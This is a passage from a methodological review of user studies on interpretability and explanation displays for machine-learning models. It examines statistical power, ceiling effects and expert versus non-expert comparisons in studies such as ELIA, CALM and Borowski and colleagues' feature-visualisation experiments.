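People using ExCritique identified 0.75 more problems on average (95% interval 0.04 to 1.47), so the true gain could be close to zero. The study also measured performance in two ways, and doubling the p-value to allow for this would raise it to .08.

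The larger difficulty is that nobody checked whether the problems were real. Hossain and colleagues counted any example that a participant raised a concern about. They had encouraged participants to look for disagreements between the scores, and ExCritique has ready-made filters for finding these. The tool could therefore have raised the count by making suspicious examples easier to find, even if many were harmless.

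They attribute the pattern to baseline users jumping between examples at random and so covering more of them. The averages don't support this, since people opened slightly more examples with ExCritique. They also expect ExCritique's advantage to grow with practice. This is plausible because several participants needed time to learn the scores and controls, but a study with two ten-minute sessions can't show it.

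This is still a much better design than a case study, because it could have found ExCritique to be worse, and on usability it did, slightly. The main result would have been far more convincing if the researchers had asked independent judges to label a few hundred explanations beforehand, then counted the real errors and false alarms each participant reported.

### Whether experts keep using a tool

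A tool that does well in a ten-minute trial may never be used at work, where the main alternative is often a spreadsheet. *Automatic Histograms* (2024) reports interviews with ten professionals at a large technology company who worked with text data, mostly for language models. They usually explored the data by scanning examples in a spreadsheet or a plain data file. Most wanted to use visualisations but found them too much trouble to create.

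Experts also have difficulties beyond installing a tool. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports a study of 18 practitioners at a large technology company, who had very similar difficulties despite their different tasks. Some of these difficulties came from working out what question to ask, and others from investigating a model with colleagues whose teams had different habits. The paper describes self-reported experts as "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular help while they use a method. A tutorial that people read once or a single demonstration before a trial won't provide that help.

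*State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) reports that researchers rarely assess visualisation systems in the field where people are meant to use them, beyond simplified scenarios or a few examples. ActiVis is unusual because Facebook deployed it on its own platform. With a tool like that, a team could count how many engineers return to it after a month without a reminder, and ask them what they changed because of it.

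Even heavy use wouldn't show that people read the displays correctly. In the 2020 study, one participant trusted SHAP partly because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". Popularity can make misreading worse if each new user assumes earlier users have checked the tool.

### An expert evaluation that could fail

Suppose a team has built a display of neuron activations to help engineers repair a program that sorts questions into categories. The team could test it as follows:

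1. **Plant a fault.** Add the word "please" to most of the training questions about numbers and to hardly any others. The model will probably learn to treat "please" as a sign of a number question, and the team should confirm this before the trial. Train a second model without the fault, so that people who report a problem everywhere don't get a perfect score.
2. **Choose a realistic baseline.** Give people the same questions and predictions in a spreadsheet, with a notebook for writing code. If each person uses both tools, plant a different fault of similar difficulty for the second session, and vary which tool comes first.
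3. **Recruit outsiders.** Invite engineers who had no part in the design, and check their experience in a short conversation. If the gain is as large relative to its spread as ExCritique's was, about 27 people would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller gain would require more.
4. **Measure the repair.** Ask each person whether the model has a fault, where it comes from and what one change they would make to the training data. Make that change, retrain the model and count how many new questions containing "please" it misfiles. Record false alarms and the time people took, including the time they needed to learn the tool.
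5. **Write down beforehand what would count as failure.** For example, the team could agree to drop the display if engineers using it don't repair more models than they do with the spreadsheet, however much they say they like it.

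## Testing the same display on experts and non-experts

A designer who wants one display for both audiences needs to know whether non-experts can read it as well as experts, and whether it helps both groups. Separate trials can't settle this, because newcomers' quiz scores can't be compared with engineers' success at finding planted faults. A few studies have tested both groups on the same material, but most had too few participants or used tasks that were too easy to reveal a difference between the groups.

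### Predicting what activates part of an image network

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful of these comparisons. It tested a technique for showing what one part of a photo-classifying network responds to.

When a convolutional network slides a kernel across an image, it produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Feature visualisation searches for an artificial image that makes the average activation in this grid as high as possible:

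$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} a_{h,w}(x)$$

Here $a_{h,w}(x)$ is the activation at row *h* and column *w* when the network processes image *x*, and the grid has *H* rows and *W* columns. The program typically starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the average. This alone produces noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints that make the result look more natural. Some of a picture's clarity may therefore come from the constraints.

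#### The task and the first experiment

Each question in the experiment showed two photographs in the middle of the screen. One activated a particular feature map very strongly and the other very weakly, and the participant had to pick the one with the strong activation. Reference images appeared on either side, typically nine that activated the map most and nine that activated it least. The references were either synthetic images made by feature visualisation or ordinary photographs.

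In the first experiment, ten people who already knew about convolutional networks answered questions on 45 feature maps. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images as references and 92% with photographs. Without any references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. Photographs helped more even though the synthetic images activated the feature maps roughly ten times as strongly.

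Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the two images participants chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a fair answer for most users, but a researcher might still want synthetic images to separate two things that usually appear together in photographs, such as a dog and its collar.

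#### Experts and non-experts

The second experiment compared 10 experts with 13 non-experts. Experts only had to be familiar with convolutional networks, though most also knew about feature visualisation. The researchers told the non-experts, without mentioning feature maps, that a computer program had "favorite images" and asked them which photograph would be another favourite.

The two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), which surprised the researchers, but this doesn't establish that they were equally good. With groups of 10 and 13, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. If individual scores typically vary by five percentage points around their group's average, 1.2 standard deviations is six points.

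The experiment is more conclusive about the benefit of replacing synthetic images with photographs. Both groups benefited, and the published test statistics imply that their gains differed by at most about 36% of the average gain (the far end of a 95% interval). For example, if photographs added 15 points on average, the two groups' gains would differ by no more than about five points. This precision was possible in such a small study because each person answered 160 main questions, half with synthetic images and half with photographs.

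The task probably explains much of the similarity, because matching pictures requires no knowledge of neural networks. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, and the non-experts in particular said this helped them learn new strategies. People using an interpretability interface rarely get such feedback.

Borowski and colleagues suggest that future studies may not need selected experts and could recruit larger numbers of lay people. This is sensible for tasks like theirs, but it would be a mistake when testing a tool meant to help engineers repair a model, because recognising the photographs that most strongly activate a feature map is only a small part of that job. The result may also not hold for attention heads or other parts of a language model, whose inputs are harder to compare at a glance.

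### Near-perfect scores in the ELIA study

ELIA, which adds written explanations to research charts, is more relevant to current interests because it displays a language model. Eighteen students spent about an hour with the tool and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Novices averaged 0.95 out of 1, intermediates 0.98, and "experts", the students with the most experience of language models, 1.00.

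Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score (0.30, p = 0.23). They take this as a sign that ELIA reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels.

#### What a correlation of 0.30 means with 18 people

An approximate 95% interval shows how little this correlation rules out. The usual method first converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is easier to calculate:

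$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With *r* = 0.30 and *n* = 18, *z* is about 0.31 and the standard error about 0.26. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to *r* gives an interval from −0.19 to 0.67. That range runs from more experienced students doing slightly worse to experience strongly predicting who understood the displays.

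If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of 18 people would find it significant less than a quarter of the time. A study would need about 85 people to find it significant 80% of the time.

#### What the questions could measure

More participants wouldn't have helped much with these questions, because scores were already at or near the maximum. Novices averaged 0.95 on nine questions, which means they missed less than half a question each on average. The experts got everything right, so they had no way to show any greater understanding.

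The students' ratings also suggest that the questions were easy. The attribution heatmap got the lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5, and participants called heatmaps confusing. Even if all the novices' mistakes had been on that page, they would still have averaged about 85% there. Either the questions didn't depend on the confusing parts of the display, or people had help with them. Participants often relied on the facilitator for context.

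A bigger omission is that nobody answered the questions without ELIA's explanations, so the study didn't establish that there was a gap for them to narrow. The published scores are consistent with novices scoring 0.60 on the charts alone, which would mean the explanations helped a great deal, or 0.94, which would mean they made almost no difference.

### Two studies of predictions from tables

Two more studies from 2026 report separate results for people with more and less machine-learning experience. Both use models that make predictions from tables of data, so they show how people read charts about features such as age or temperature, not displays of a neural network's internals.

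#### DashAI

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave ten novices and ten experts the three kinds of explanation in DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. The first shows how the predicted probability changes as a single feature changes. The second shuffles each feature in turn and measures how much worse the model performs. The third is a version of SHAP, the method behind some of the charts in Kaur and colleagues' studies.

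At least 80% of participants succeeded at each of the five tasks involving explanations. But the researchers report these rates only for both groups combined, so designers can't compare experts with novices, which is the comparison they would want most. The hardest task, generating and analysing a SHAP explanation, had an 80% success rate, so four of the 20 participants failed. All four could have been novices, which would mean 60% of novices and 100% of experts succeeded, or two could have come from each group.

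Reporting the failures by group would be useful, but it could not have settled whether the two groups differed. Even if all four failures were in one group, a standard exact test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

Novices were more satisfied with the explanations overall, while experts more often found them incomplete or short of detail. The difference in satisfaction was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.082). The test also used only whether each person's satisfaction score was above or below the median, not how far from it. Novices reported more trust as well, but the answers to the trust questionnaire were not very consistent (a reliability of 0.60, where 0.70 is the usual minimum).

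Abarca and colleagues conclude that novices benefit from simple explanations and experts need depth. This is plausible, but user satisfaction is weak evidence for it. Experts may be less satisfied because they know what is missing, and novices may be pleased with a chart they have misread.

#### CALM

In the other study, the display seems to have helped experts much more than non-experts. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a variation on the generalised additive model. The ordinary model draws one curve per feature, which works badly when a feature's effect depends on another feature. In a model that predicts bicycle rentals, for example, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. At 8 am, CALM adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off, so it draws two curves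 for the hour and labels each with the condition it applies to.

The usual alternative keeps the single curve and adds a heatmap for each important pair of features. The reader has to combine the curve with the heatmaps to work out the effect of the hour.

Twenty-five people answered two questions about the hour with each display, such as how long it takes to lower the prediction by 50 rentals. They got 54% right with CALM and 34% with the heatmaps (p < 0.05). Thirteen of them had rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, and the paper gives their scores separately. Subtracting these from the totals gives the scores of the other 12:

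| Group | Correct with CALM | Correct with heatmaps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 self-rated advanced or expert users | 17 of 26 (65%) | 8 of 26 (31%) | 35 points |
| 12 others | 10 of 24 (42%) | 9 of 24 (38%) | 4 points |

Nearly all the improvement with CALM's curves came from the more experienced group. The less experienced participants got just one more answer right, so a designer who read only the overall figures would wrongly conclude that the curves made the model easier for everybody.

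The numbers are too small to be sure of this pattern. Two more correct answers with CALM would have tripled the second group's gain, and the paper reports no test of whether the groups' gains differed. The comparison between displays is also flawed, as the paper acknowledges, because everyone used CALM first, after a warm-up with the same kind of plot, and nobody had a warm-up with heatmaps.

Still, the pattern suggests that a display that looks simpler may not be easier for non-experts to read. The experts had an advantage only with CALM's curves, since the less experienced group did no worse on the heatmaps. Readers of the curves have to choose the right one and understand that a dotted line marks where the prediction may jump because another feature's curve changes. People used to reading model plots may learn these rules quickly, while others may need more practice.

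### What each group reads into an explanation

Two people can also answer a question equally well but form different beliefs about the model. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed studying this by giving the same explanation to two related groups, such as the engineers and the riders of self-driving cars.

In an experiment reported in *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) had people with and without a background in AI watch three robots fetch food for stranded space explorers across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. One robot gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language, another only described what it was doing, and the third displayed the Q-values that determined its choices. Q-values are numbers that estimate how good each available action is in the current situation.

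All three robots took exactly the same steps, so any difference in how people rated them had to come from the explanations. This is a strength of the design, because if one robot had moved more sensibly, its ratings would have reflected both its movement and its explanations.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, and the people with an AI background were more likely to do so. Q-values can show that the robot preferred going left to going right, but not why. If left scores 0.8 and right scores 0.3, the robot may be avoiding a boulder, heading for the food or both. Someone who knows how such numbers are produced may supply a reason themselves and then treat it as something the robot displayed.

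Each group also used the explanations in ways the designers had not intended. Ehsan and colleagues mention an earlier study showing that people's backgrounds can change how they interpret a model's accuracy score. Business analysts used the score to judge whether the model was good or bad, while data scientists thought about which kinds of error contributed to it.

The robot study measured impressions of the robots, such as how confident, intelligent and understandable they seemed, so it doesn't show which group understood the robots better. But its result on numbers fits Kaur and colleagues' finding that practitioners rated scrambled charts about as reasonable as correct ones. A designer shouldn't assume that only newcomers need a note about what a number leaves out.

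#### Checking whether one group gains more

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the largest recent study of explanations for mixed audiences, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) also examined who benefited most. They showed 128 people charts from seven scenarios, with and without a written explanation that a language model had produced from an image of the chart. With the explanations, participants rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust 0.26 points higher.

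The gain was largest for people who had seen the fewest explanations of this kind. A result like this would justify adding text for newcomers and letting experts hide it. But Truss and colleagues measured only perceived understanding, which predicted quiz scores poorly in Cho and colleagues' trial.

The rating scale may also have contributed to the pattern. Someone who rates their understanding at 4.8 can go up by only 0.2, while someone who starts at 3 can go up by 2. The same explanation could therefore look more helpful to beginners even if it taught both groups equally well. Questions about the charts with right and wrong answers, some hard enough to challenge experienced readers, would help to separate a real difference in learning from an effect of the scale.

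### Dermatologists and blackjack players

A paper can include both specialists and lay people without comparing them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment with 12 doctors and trainees who specialised in dermatology and another with 104 people who played blackjack. The doctors count as domain experts rather than computing experts, since most of them didn't have much experience with computing.

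Both experiments used concept bottleneck models, neural networks that first predict concepts people can recognise and then base their answer on those concepts. The concepts include "plaque" and "scale" for a skin photograph, and the total value of the cards for a hand of blackjack. Some participants could move a slider to correct a concept and see whether the model changed its answer.

| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
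|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnose ten skin photographs | Play 15 games, 14 of them with advice |
| Accuracy of the model | 70% on these photographs | 99% or 81% on test hands, depending on the group |
| Explanations | Concepts and sliders for everyone, heatmaps for one of two groups | Eight groups, from no explanation to all three kinds |
| Agreement with the model when people used the sliders | 78.1% | 86.7% |
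| Agreement when they didn't | 81.8% | 77.1% |

In the last two rows, specialists who used the sliders agreed with the model less, while lay people who used them agreed with it more. One possible explanation is that the specialists discovered the model's mistakes and the lay people were easily persuaded.

But almost everything else differed too. The doctors' model was wrong on three of the ten photographs, so a closer look gave them good reason to disagree with it. Many of the blackjack players had a model that almost never made a mistake, and they could reasonably have agreed with it more after looking closely. If the doctors' model had been right 99% of the time, they might have shown the opposite pattern.

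Participants could also choose whether to use the sliders. Only seven of the 12 doctors and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders used them. These people may have used them mainly on difficult cases, or may have been more sceptical to begin with, so even within one experiment the sliders may not have caused the difference in agreement.

Agreement is an unreliable measure of trust in any case. Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders helped doctors bring their trust into line with the model's accuracy, partly because doctors agreed with its original answers 66% of the time when they used the sliders, close to its accuracy of 70%. But suppose a model is right about seven photographs out of ten, and a doctor agrees with it on seven. The doctor could get all ten diagnoses right by overruling only the model's three mistakes, or get only four right by accepting those mistakes and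 overruling three correct answers.

Furby and colleagues reasonably chose the two settings to see how people work with such models in similar but distinct situations. To learn what medical expertise contributes, they would have to show the same photographs and model to dermatologists and, say, medical students. The dermatologists would almost certainly make better diagnoses, so the useful comparison would be how much each group improved when shown the explanations.

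### Designing a sound comparison

A good comparison therefore needs at least two groups and two versions of the display. Suppose a team adds text to its charts and measures these average scores:

| | Charts only | Charts with text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| Experts | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

The team's main question is whether the gains differ:

$$D = (N_{\text{text}} - N_{\text{charts}}) - (E_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{charts}}) = 20 - 10 = 10$$

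*N* and *E* are the average scores of the non-experts and the experts. Researchers have to test *D* itself. A significant gain for non-experts but not for experts doesn't show that the gains differ, because the non-expert group may be larger or have less varied scores.

#### A task that both groups can attempt

The task has to make sense to people who have never trained a model, without being so general that experts learn nothing from the display. Borowski and colleagues' picture-matching task is a good starting point. A team could adapt it to language models by showing participants several passages that strongly activate one attention head and asking which of two new passages will activate it too. Anyone can try this, and the correct answer comes from the model's activations, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right.

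The two audiences also use the display for different purposes, so a shared task can show only whether both can read it. Researchers would still need to test whether engineers can use it to find a planted fault and whether newcomers can use it to learn how the model produces text.

#### Room at the top

In the invented example, the experts start at 70% and could gain as much as the non-experts. If they started at 90%, they could gain at most 10 points, and the text would seem to help non-experts more even if it were equally useful to both.

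A team can avoid this by trying the questions on a few people from each group before the trial. If experts get nearly everything right with the old display, the questions need to be harder. An easy way to do this in the attention-head task is to choose two passages that activate the head to more similar degrees. Borowski and colleagues, who had used only extreme cases, planned the same change for their photographs. Questions that everybody gets wrong are no better, since the groups then score equally low.

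#### Enough people, or enough questions

Comparing how much experts and non-experts gain from a display takes many more participants than comparing two displays. Suppose scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points and each person sees only one display. A study would then need about 126 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the displays. For the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups' gains, it would need four times as many, or about 500. Half of them would have to be experts, who are hard to recruit.

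A study needs fewer people if each person uses both displays, with different questions and in a varied order. If individual gains also have a standard deviation of 20 points, 63 people per group would be enough. Asking more questions reduces the number further because each person's gain then depends less on luck. The photograph experiment had 160 questions per person, and the CALM study had two with each display.

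Having the same people use both versions doesn't work for a teaching tool, because they carry what they learn from the first into the second. A team with a tutorial for newcomers would do better to spend its money on a large trial with newcomers alone, and ask a few experts to check the quiz answers.
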